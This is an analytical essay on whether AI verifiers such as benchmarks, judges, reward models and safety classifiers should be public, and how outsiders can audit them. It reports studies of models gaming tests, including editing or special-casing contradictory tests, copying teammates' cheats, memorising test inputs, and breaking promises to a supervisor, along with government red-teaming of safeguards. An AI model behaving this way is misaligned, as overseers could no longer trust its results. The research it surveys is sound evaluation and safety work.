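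Even so, the verdicts alone didn't show which passes involved cheating. The verifier checked the flags correctly, but a correct flag was no longer good evidence of hacking skill. A stricter warning, which threatened automatic failure, cut the share of cheated passes to 5.9%. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend stronger measures: no internet access, better isolation of the test environment, and unreleased challenges.

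The first two measures let an evaluator use public tests without letting the model look up the answers. For example, Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research organisation blocks network access when running the benchmark and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. These steps cannot remove a solution that the model memorised in training, and only test items that were never public protect against that.

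This evidence supports hiding test items and answers. It doesn't show that the rubric or the judge's code should be secret too, because a model can't learn the answer to an unseen question from a rubric that applies to all questions.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, is the best-known case of a benchmark that became less useful because it was public, and it supports both sides. It contains reports of bugs and missing features from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the changes that resolved them. A model receives a report and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own change. It passes if the updated code passes the tests, which the model does not see while it works.

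Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported results on it for almost every major model. OpenAI stopped reporting its own results in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

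One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the human-written solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Keeping the tests secret would not have prevented this, because the solutions were in popular open-source projects before the benchmark existed, and AI developers train on such projects.

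The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, but it means that about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, were faulty, not counting any faults in the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

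The two faults made each other worse. A model that had memorized the original solution could supply the name or feature that an unfair test required, and so pass a test that a model without that exposure would fail. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. So scores increasingly reflected exposure to the answers, and the false rejections fell mainly on models without it.

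OpenAI's engineers could have found these faults just as well in confidential tests, as supporters of closed verifiers can point out. But an owner has to decide to look, and what happened next suggests that relying on this is unwise. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, much of which is public. The next day a user of the forum LessWrong, who had audited 100 of its problems at random, warned in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that many tests barely checked the required function. One test required a wrong result because the benchmark had copied it from a time when the project itself contained the bug.

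OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Engineers had found faults in 249 of the 731 public tasks. An uninvited reader had given the warning more than four months earlier, which was possible only because the tests were public. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark by July, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

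Users can learn from the audit that a test is lenient, but developers can also learn from it where an incomplete program will pass. The warning is probably worth that risk for a benchmark that its owner can repair or retire. The risk is harder to justify for a verifier that is used to train models every day and that nobody can quickly replace. OpenAI concluded that the field needs more benchmarks whose tasks experts write privately, even though these cost more to make.

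### Trade secrets

Owners also keep verifiers closed for commercial reasons. An owner may have paid doctors to write rubrics or raters to label thousands of replies, and a competitor could copy the result without paying for it. Trask and colleagues distinguish this secrecy from the kind that prevents gaming. Evaluators hide their prompts so that a benchmark stays useful for longer, whereas developers hide a model's weights and code to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator's code can also contain trade secrets.

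The usual reply to the trade secrecy argument is that secrecy serves the owner but doesn't make the check more accurate. The verifier's error rates get worse if a policy model trains on the test items, but not if a competitor copies the rubric to grade its own products. An owner who cites both trade secrecy and the risk of gaming should therefore say which parts of the verifier each reason covers.

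The commercial argument still has some force, because a good verifier costs money and fewer companies would build one if they couldn't recover the cost. But that is a reason to keep the verifier from competitors, not from an independent auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and doesn't sell verifiers.

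## The case for testing closed verifiers from outside

A third group would leave verifiers closed and judge them by their verdicts. On this view, a safety classifier that reliably blocks harmful replies is a good one however it works. An auditor can measure its reliability by submitting replies and counting the mistakes. The owner publishes nothing that a developer could exploit, and the public doesn't have to rely on the owner's claims about how well the classifier works.

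### Why start with the verdicts

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor of an AI system might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or design can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who has only these can't tell how the finished system behaves. The auditor can find out by querying the trained model, so Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum. The same reasoning applies to verifiers. Two judges can apply the same rubric to the same essay and disagree, so an auditor who has read the rubric still needs to see verdicts.

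Black-box access also exposes few trade secrets. It lets auditors choose the inputs, so they can test situations that have not yet arisen, before anyone relies on the system. The same test can be used on very different systems. For example, an auditor could give the same 1,000 medical replies to a reward model, a language-model judge and their successors.

Cen and Alur add that software is better suited to this kind of audit than people are. To test a company's human recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them all and have them assess invented applicants, and the recruiters could behave better than usual during the test. A program can easily answer thousands of queries. But its owner could submit a special version for the audit or change the verifier afterwards, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour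 in practice. They list protection against manipulation as a subject for future work.

Auditors also can't learn anything about a developer's intentions from verdicts, as Cen and Alur accept. Some faults may never appear in any outputs that an auditor could realistically sample.

### Estimating the error rates

An auditor can measure a verifier's error rates by submitting outputs of known quality and counting the mistakes separately for good and bad outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports such counts. The benchmark concerns specifications, formal statements of what a program must do, written for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote specifications for programming-contest problems, then judged whether each of the 527 that compiled was correct. The researchers labeled these specifications using an evaluator that tries each one on concrete test cases.

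| Label from the test cases | Judge approved | Judge rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 good specifications | 310 | 26 | 7.7% false rejects |
| 191 bad specifications | 49 | 142 | 25.7% false accepts |

The judge was right about 86% of all the specifications, a figure that hides how often it approved bad ones. Another sample of the same size would have given somewhat different rates. A simple 95% interval for an error rate, based on *n* outputs, is

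rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*)

For the false-accept rate, *n* is 191, because only bad specifications can produce a false accept. The interval runs from 19.5% to 31.8% for the false-accept rate and from 4.9% to 10.6% for the false-reject rate. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so an auditor would need about 7,300 bad specifications to estimate this false-accept rate to within one percentage point.

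The interval accounts for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes. Some of the 336 specifications labelled good may have faults that the test cases missed, in which case a few of the judge's 26 "false" rejections could be correct.

Once an auditor knows the error rates, even a fairly inaccurate verifier can be useful for measuring how good a policy model is. The share of good outputs in a batch is

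share of good outputs = (share approved − false-accept rate) ÷ (1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate)

Suppose the same judge approves 700 of 1,000 new specifications. The measured rates imply that about 666 of the 1,000 are good, but the false-accept rate is uncertain, and varying it across its interval changes the estimate from 694 to 632. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a related approach, treating verdicts as noisy labels and using a judge's estimated error rates to certify that a model's own failure rate is below a safety threshold. The calculation supports the third group's position because it doesn't require knowing how the judge works. However, the error rates must still hold for the new batch, and the calculation can't identify which of the 700 approvals are wrong.

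### What a clean test proves

If the verifier makes no mistakes in the sample, the interval formula gives 0% ± 0%, which is clearly too optimistic. A better method asks how bad the verifier could be and still have a clean record. If its true false-accept rate is *p*, the chance that it rejects all of *n* independent bad outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

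The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If a verifier rejects all 3,000 bad outputs in a test, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its false-accept rate is no more than 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would still approve about 1,000 of every million bad outputs, and a verifier that screens a popular chatbot or scores a long training run could plausibly receive a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million trials without a false accept. The trials also have to be independent. Testing 100 slight variants of each of 30 wrong answers is much closer to running 30 trials than 3,000.

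How much a test proves also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only on strong evidence. Suppose a rule says that a verifier may accept at most 1% of bad outputs, and the auditor tests it on 50. An auditor who presumes compliance, and wants at most a 5% risk of failing a verifier that complies, will fail it only if it accepts at least three. A verifier that actually accepts 4% of bad outputs would then pass about two times out of three. If the auditor instead presumes that the verifier breaks the rule, the owner has to show that it complies, which takes about 300 bad outputs with no false accepts.

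New York City left this choice open in Local Law 144, which has governed automated hiring tools since 2023. The rules call for "statistically significant" bias audits but don't specify what auditors should presume. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as possible. A significant result can also only be evidence against a presumption, so under this one an unbiased tool would have no proper way to produce the result the rules ask for.

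Repeated audits weaken the evidence further, even if the auditor uses new items each time. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad verifier, an owner who submits 20 bad versions, each to a new test, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### Outputs unlike the sample

These figures apply only to the kind of output the auditor sampled. Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy model's wrong answers has a form that the verifier always accepts. A random sample of 3,000 wrong answers has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If the next policy model writes half its wrong answers in that form, the verifier will accept at least half of that model's wrong answers.

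Results can also differ sharply between collections of test items. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a language-model judge that flags Lean statements that do not match the informal mathematics they are meant to express. On one collection, 90.5% of its 799 flags were right. On graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 of 143, and only 40 of those flags (51.3%) were right. The gap is too large to be explained by chance. The judge's overall accuracy of 84.5% does not show this gap, because most of the statements came from other collections.

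These percentages show the share of flags that were right, which depends on how many statements were faulty to begin with as well as on the verifier's error rates. An auditor therefore needs to report the rates of both false flags and missed faults for each kind of output.

A verifier's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the output. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that language models were more likely to overrate code by other language models than code by people. Every judge in the study underrated the correctness of human-written code. An auditor who tested such a judge on programmers' mistakes would probably underestimate its false-accept rate on AI-written code, which is what most verifiers now have to check. In 37% of the false accepts the researchers examined, the judge had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check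 that the task description explicitly required.

An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling each kind of output separately and drawing new samples whenever the policy model changes. This works best for a verifier that only screens finished outputs. If developers train a model on the verdicts, some errors may appear only during that training, after the auditor has drawn the sample.

### Tests that need no labelled outputs

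Thousands of bad outputs with reliable labels are expensive, above all if doctors or mathematicians have to supply the labels. For some tests the auditor doesn't need them, because it is clear how the verdict ought to change when the output changes. Hersch, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Judge*, apply this idea to judges that score Lean theorems and specifications. The judge compares each candidate with a reference version of known quality, as the sister paper *CertJudge* explains. The researchers check four properties:

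- **Identity:** a copy of the reference should score as a perfect match.
- **Bug monotonicity:** the score should fall when someone inserts a bug.
- **Specification monotonicity:** the score should fall when someone removes part of the specification.
- **Stability:** the score should stay much the same when the judge repeats the task or receives a reworded prompt.

A specification for a sorting program might require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification, so a good judge should give the shortened specification a lower score. A script can delete the requirement, and nobody has to rate the result.

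*Certifying the Judge* combines the four properties into a trust index and compares it with how well each judge agrees with human ratings. The eight judges included leading models, weaker baselines, a simple count of the edits separating two texts, and random scores. The rank correlation between the index and human agreement was between 0.738 and 0.905, depending on the set of human labels. A value of 1 would mean that both put the judges in the same order. This is encouraging, but eight judges is a small sample, and random scores are easy to rank below a leading model. The results are weaker evidence of whether the index can separate two good judges.

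Specification monotonicity was the best single predictor of human agreement, followed by bug monotonicity. Identity and stability were weaker predictors, which makes sense because a judge that gives everything full marks passes both. A judge could satisfy all four properties and still have a consistent bias, for example towards long comments. The researchers needed a small set of human ratings to calibrate the index, and they do not claim that it guarantees reliability in use.

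Most of these checks work on a closed verifier because they require only submitting inputs and seeing scores. The exception is the reworded prompt, because an outside auditor usually can't change a closed judge's instructions. A verifier that returns only pass or fail is harder to test this way, because an inserted bug might lower the internal score without changing the verdict.

### What government testers received

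Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. Cen and Alur note that auditors can do better by choosing each input based on earlier verdicts. Red-teamers, who deliberately search for inputs on which a system fails, also do this.

In 2025, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), red-teamed the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those safeguards include verifiers. Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to detect attempts to get around its models' restrictions, and OpenAI uses monitor models to check for biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) list what the testers received.

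| | From Anthropic, for both institutes | From OpenAI, for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Prototypes and later versions | Non-public prototypes |
| Models | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Versions without certain guardrails |
| Documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, detailed content policy | Safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |
| Intermediate information | Live classifier scores | The monitor's written reasoning |
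| Testing conditions | Daily contact at critical times | Some safeguards and account bans switched off |

AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. A general method of evading them now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings along the way. At Anthropic, one discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of repairing a single weakness.

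CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the design, and it later tested the released product. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of CAISI's report.

Both companies concluded that deeper access made the testing more effective. According to Anthropic, the documents helped testers concentrate on promising areas, and the live scores let them refine their attempts. OpenAI found that the monitor's reasoning helped AISI find weaknesses more efficiently. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also reports that non-public tools and details of the safeguards benefited its evaluations. None of the three reports a comparison with a team that had only black-box access, and all had reasons to present the collaboration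 as a success. Still, the companies had little to gain by exaggerating the value of access that many developers would rather not give.

By the usual grades of access, this test was grey-box rather than black-box, because the testers saw classifier scores and a monitor's reasoning, which count as intermediate information. They also had design documents. Neither company lists weights or activations among what it shared. Switching off some safeguards addressed one of Casper and colleagues' complaints, that an outer filter can hide the behaviour of the check behind it. The verifiers stayed closed to the public, so the episode supports the view that outsiders can usefully test a verifier that has not been published. But it counts against the stronger claim that verdicts are all an auditor needs.

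OpenAI adds that real attackers would not have had AISI's information or its protection from bans, so they would have had much more trouble discovering some of the same failures. A black-box test with ordinary access therefore shows more realistically what such attackers can do, but it may miss weaknesses that someone with more time or a leaked document would find.

Red-teaming doesn't replace the random sample either. A dozen reports show that a safeguard had at least a dozen weaknesses, but not how often it fails on ordinary traffic or how many weaknesses remain. The rule of three doesn't apply because the testers didn't choose their inputs at random.

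### Access by consent

Some outside tests need no permission. Cen and Alur mention auditors who never notify the company they are testing. Such auditors can test a safety classifier in a public chatbot, at least until the company bans their accounts. But they have no way to submit anything to a reward model that a developer uses only in training.

The institutes' deeper access in 2025 rested on voluntary agreements, and one of the companies, Anthropic, did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and that similar US organisations did get access. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that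 the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

It remains unclear why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing by the UK's AISI. Anthropic had limited the model to selected US organisations, but its predecessor, Mythos 5, was also restricted when AISI tested it. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that neither side had ended the relationship or ruled out later access. Later testing can still find faults, but not in time for the company to correct them before launch.

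An owner's consent may not be enough if its government objects. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). It had reportedly withdrawn the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). On 1 December, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so they measured what the models could do, not how well the safeguards would have stopped them.

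Cen and Alur's choice of presumption also affects what happens when an owner refuses access. If a regulator presumed a verifier inadequate until tests showed otherwise, the owner would fail the audit. Under a voluntary agreement, the owner can refuse and launch anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

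## Does knowing how a verifier decides make gaming worse?

Keeping secret how a verifier decides makes it harder to check, which may be worth accepting if publication would let many more bad outputs through. Research on rules for judging people suggests that publishing a naive rule invites gaming, but hiding a well-designed one can make it less accurate. With AI models, the effect of openness depends a lot on which part of the verifier the model knows about. Models that can see the test items often game them, but a model that learns it will be judged on honesty may become more honest.

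### Adapting to a known rule

Strategic classification is the study of rules that accept or reject people who can change what the rule measures. In the usual example, a bank looks at loan applicants' finances, and some applicants open extra credit cards, which do nothing for their ability to repay. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, describe the standard model, which dates from 2016, as a game with two moves. First the bank commits to a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Then each applicant, whose real features are *x*, presents whichever features *u* make this quantity largest:

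*f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*)

Here *c* is the cost of getting from *x* to *u*. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so applicants who would be rejected make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, as long as it costs less than 2. They end up just inside the acceptance boundary. Applicants who would pass anyway, or for whom passing would cost too much, change nothing. The bank's error is the share of applicants it misjudges after everyone has adapted. Applicants' true quality stays the same, so the model leaves out honest improvement.

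Suppose candidates' exam scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who score 60 or more deserve to pass. Any candidate can add up to 10 points by padding their answers without improving them. If the examiner publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone between 50 and 60 pads their answers to reach 60, and the exam wrongly passes 10% of all candidates.

An examiner who expects padding can publish a mark of 70 instead. Candidates between 60 and 70 pad their answers and pass, while nobody below 60 can reach the mark. The exam now makes no errors, even though everyone knows the rule and many respond to it. But the deserving candidates between 60 and 70 have to pad, and if they are too honest to do so, the exam wrongly rejects them all.

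### The price of opacity

Earlier work assumed that everyone knew the rule. Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens when the owner hides it and people have to guess it from the decisions they can see, such as which of their friends got loans. Hiding a rule rarely stops people from trying to work it out. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

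The price of opacity compares the error of the same rule in both situations:

price of opacity = (error when people respond to their guess) − (error when people respond to the published rule)

If the price is positive, publishing the rule makes it more accurate. If it is negative, secrecy does.

Suppose the exam's pass mark is secretly 60 but all the candidates believe it is 65. Those between 55 and 65 pad their answers to reach 65. Those between 50 and 55 could have reached 60, but they don't try because they think they can't pass. Only the 5% of candidates between 55 and 60 pass when they shouldn't, so the price of opacity is 5% − 10%, or −5 percentage points.

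Now suppose the pass mark is secretly 70 and the candidates again believe it is 65. Those between 60 and 65 pad only up to 65 and fail. Those between 65 and 70 think they are safe, change nothing and also fail. The exam wrongly rejects 10% of all candidates, whereas it made no errors when the mark was published, so the price of opacity is +10 percentage points.

| Pass mark | Published | Hidden, believed to be 55 | Hidden, believed to be 65 | Hidden, believed to be 75 |
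|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% wrongly admitted | No errors | 5% wrongly admitted | No errors |
| 70 | No errors | 10% wrongly rejected | 10% wrongly rejected | 5% wrongly rejected |

With a pass mark of 60, only undeserving candidates need to pad, so any confusion about the mark helps the examiner. With a pass mark of 70, the exam works only if deserving candidates know how much to pad, so confusion can only do harm. Secrecy therefore helps when a rule doesn't account for gaming, but hurts when the rule was designed with gaming in mind. An owner who designs a rule this way and then hides it as an extra precaution may undo the benefit of that design.

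The harm can be large even if people guess almost perfectly. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and candidates believe it is 69.9. The rule and the guess disagree about only 0.1% of the original scores. But everyone between 60 and 69.9 aims for 69.9 and falls just short, so the exam wrongly rejects 10% of candidates. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result depends on whether they respond to the rule or to the guess. This set can be far bigger than the original disagreement because people who adapt all gather near the pass mark, where a small error in their guess can change the result.

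The enlargement set also shows how much secrecy could possibly gain. The rule judges some of these people correctly only when it is public, and others only when it is hidden:

price of opacity = (share judged correctly only if public) − (share judged correctly only if hidden)

The second share consists of people whom the published rule misjudges, so secrecy can't remove more errors than that rule makes. If the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error, secrecy must make the rule less accurate.

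The price of opacity could also be high in experiments on artificial data and on a large set of loan requests. In the loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who have fewer decisions to learn from. This suggests that an opaque verifier could wrongly reject a small developer's answers more often than those of a large developer that has collected thousands of verdicts, even if the answers are just as good.

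Ghalme and colleagues consider an owner who doesn't know what people will guess about the hidden rule. An owner who could predict those guesses could design the rule around them. A company that trains a policy model on its own verifier may be able to predict them because it can watch how the model adapts, but the owner of an outside benchmark usually can't.

The theory is hard to apply to AI mainly because it assumes that nobody can gain more than 10 points by gaming. An examiner who knows this limit can set the mark to allow for it. But if candidates can gain 20 points, the published mark of 70 wrongly admits everyone between 50 and 60, again 10% of the total. A policy model that trains for longer may find ways to gain more, so a mark that was high enough last month may now be too low.

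### Rules that change over time

Owners often update their verifiers, so people may know the old versions but not the current one. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied an owner who judges people one at a time and can change the rule after each decision. Their example is a university that publishes last year's admission cutoffs but not this year's. Applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. The most recent rule has a weight of 1, the one before it *γ*, then *γ*², and so on, where *γ* is between 0 and 1.

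Hiding the current rule instead of publishing it can multiply the number of mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*), which is 2 if *γ* is 0.5 and 10 if *γ* is 0.9. In other conditions the multiplier is *k*, the largest number of different starting points from which people can make themselves look the same. Shao and colleagues also give a method that keeps the multiplier to roughly the product of the two, *k* ÷ (1 − *γ*).

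The number *k* matters because hiding the rule gives its owner worse evidence. When the rule is public, applicants who can't pass have no reason to change their features, so the owner sees their real ones and can learn from them. When the rule is hidden, some of these applicants change their features in the mistaken hope of passing. A rejected applicant could then have started with any of *k* sets of features, so the owner learns less from each mistake.

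These multipliers describe the worst possible sequence of applicants. They also assume that a perfect rule exists, that the owner learns the right answer after every decision, and that the owner makes no random choices. An owner who knew the perfect rule from the start would make no mistakes either way. The result therefore matters most for verifiers that are still learning, such as a safety classifier that its owner retrains whenever someone finds a new way past it. It matters less for a benchmark with fixed answers.

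### Rules with an element of chance

An owner can also publish the whole rule but leave part of each decision to chance. Shao and colleagues mention randomness as one of several options between full openness and secrecy. Another is to publish a list of possible rules that includes the real one.

Suppose that in the exam, each point of padding takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a pass, so 10 points is again the most anyone would add. The examiner announces that everyone below 55 fails and everyone at 65 or above passes. Between those scores, the chance of passing rises by 10 percentage points for each point scored. An extra point raises the chance of passing by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth no more than the effort of adding it, so nobody gains by padding.

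The exam still misjudges 2.5% of candidates, compared with 10% under a published mark of 60. Candidates between 55 and 60 pass a quarter of the time on average, and those between 60 and 65 fail a quarter of the time. Each group is 5% of the total. With a published mark of 70, the exam would misjudge no one, but only if every deserving candidate below 70 took the trouble to pad.

A verifier's owner can apply the same idea to test items by publishing a pool of 10,000 tests and drawing 50 at random for each submission. A program that fails 5% of the pool has about an 8% chance of passing all 50. Since nobody knows which 50 will be drawn, the only sure way to pass is to be able to pass every test in the pool.

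Drawing tests at random offers less protection against someone who can try repeatedly. If each submission gets a new draw, that program has about an 80% chance of passing at least once in 20 submissions, so the owner has to limit submissions. Repetition is less of a problem in training if the score is the share of drawn tests that a program passes, because the average over many draws reflects the whole pool. But random draws can't make up for a gap in the pool, such as a missing test for empty lists.

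### When a model can see the tests

It is hard to measure whether visible tests encourage gaming, because a program that passes may be honest work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by making honest success impossible. It took programming tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, the correct answer for one input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The instructions told models to follow the description and not to change the tests. A correct program fails, so any program that passes must have gamed the test.

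In the main experiment, models could read and edit the tests. GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which a second test contradicted the first. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks:

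| Access to the tests | Gaming | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | High |
| Read only | Less, but still present | High |
| None | Near zero | Lower |

The comparison separates knowing a test from being able to edit it. Publishing a verifier lets a developer read it but not change it, so read-only access is the closer match. Read-only access reduced gaming most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly gamed the tests by editing them. It doesn't stop a model from writing a program that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, as other models did.

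The near-zero figure for hidden tests is to be expected, because a model that can't see an altered test can't know which wrong answer it requires and could pass only by luck. The experiment shows that hidden tests prevent this kind of gaming from succeeding, but not that models stop trying or that they couldn't game a hidden test whose weaknesses are easier to guess.

Hiding the tests can lower honest models' scores, much as in the exam with a hidden mark of 70. Some SWE-bench tests require details that the task description leaves out, and an honest model is unlikely to supply them unless it can read the tests. So hiding the tests reduces undeserved passes but adds undeserved failures. A clearer task description would give honest models the same help without revealing the tests.

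Besides access, the instructions, the model and the option to ask for help also affected gaming. Under looser instructions, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. Instructions to stop and report any faulty test reduced this to 1%, although the tests remained fully visible. With the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 still gamed 33%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions helped less, but giving GPT-5 a way to end the task and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 used that option much less.

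### When a model can see past verdicts

Models can also learn how to game a verifier from records of its past verdicts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of AI agents, using six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

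Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so publishing only rejections as a warning may not be safer. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An owner who wants to let the public study past verdicts therefore has reason to keep the gamed outputs away from policy models. Publishing the verifier's error rates doesn't carry this risk, because they contain no example to copy.

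### Visible tests and held-out tests

An owner can publish some tests and hold back others. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used this arrangement to measure how much a pass on visible tests is worth. Their benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. An AI agent receives a full description of what the program must do and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes within a fixed number of steps. Afterwards the researchers run held-out tests and calculate

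gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group the results, while a held-out test would require both at once. The description already states that users will combine features, so the held-out tests add no new requirements.

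Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results differed widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out scores, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough predictor of the gap on any one task. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gaps.

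One agent's supposed compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is plainly gaming. But Zhao and colleagues go too far in counting the whole gap as gaming, because an agent that honestly tried to build a database and couldn't get the features to work together would have the same kind of gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause.

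The study also didn't include agents that worked without visible tests, so it can't show how much of the gap came from seeing the tests. It does show that an agent can pass every published test and still produce a program that fails in ordinary use. An owner who publishes tests to help developers therefore needs other, unpublished tests to grade the result. The full description of the program can stay public, since it tells an honest developer what the program has to do without revealing how the owner will check it.

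### When a model learns what the verifier rewards

Publishing a verifier's rubric could have a different effect from publishing a test item, because a model can learn from a rubric what the verifier rewards in general, not just how to pass one test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested how much such knowledge changes a model's behaviour.

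The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the verifier through further training. They did not state the verifier's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement, or recognise it as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. For each belief, another model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treated the belief as fact. The documents described only what the verifier rewards, never how an AI system responds, so that the model would have no example to imitate.

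A model might also assume that its developers want whatever the verifier rewards, and so follow the verifier only to please them. To separate the two motives, the researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the verifier rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two goals swapped. The first copy should be more honest if the model cares only about its developers' wishes, and the second should be more honest if the model follows the verifier.

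The main test was a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model can either keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it and complete the task. Højmark and colleagues gave this task to two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Both came from a training run for o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

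| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the verifier rewards completion | Promise broken if the verifier rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

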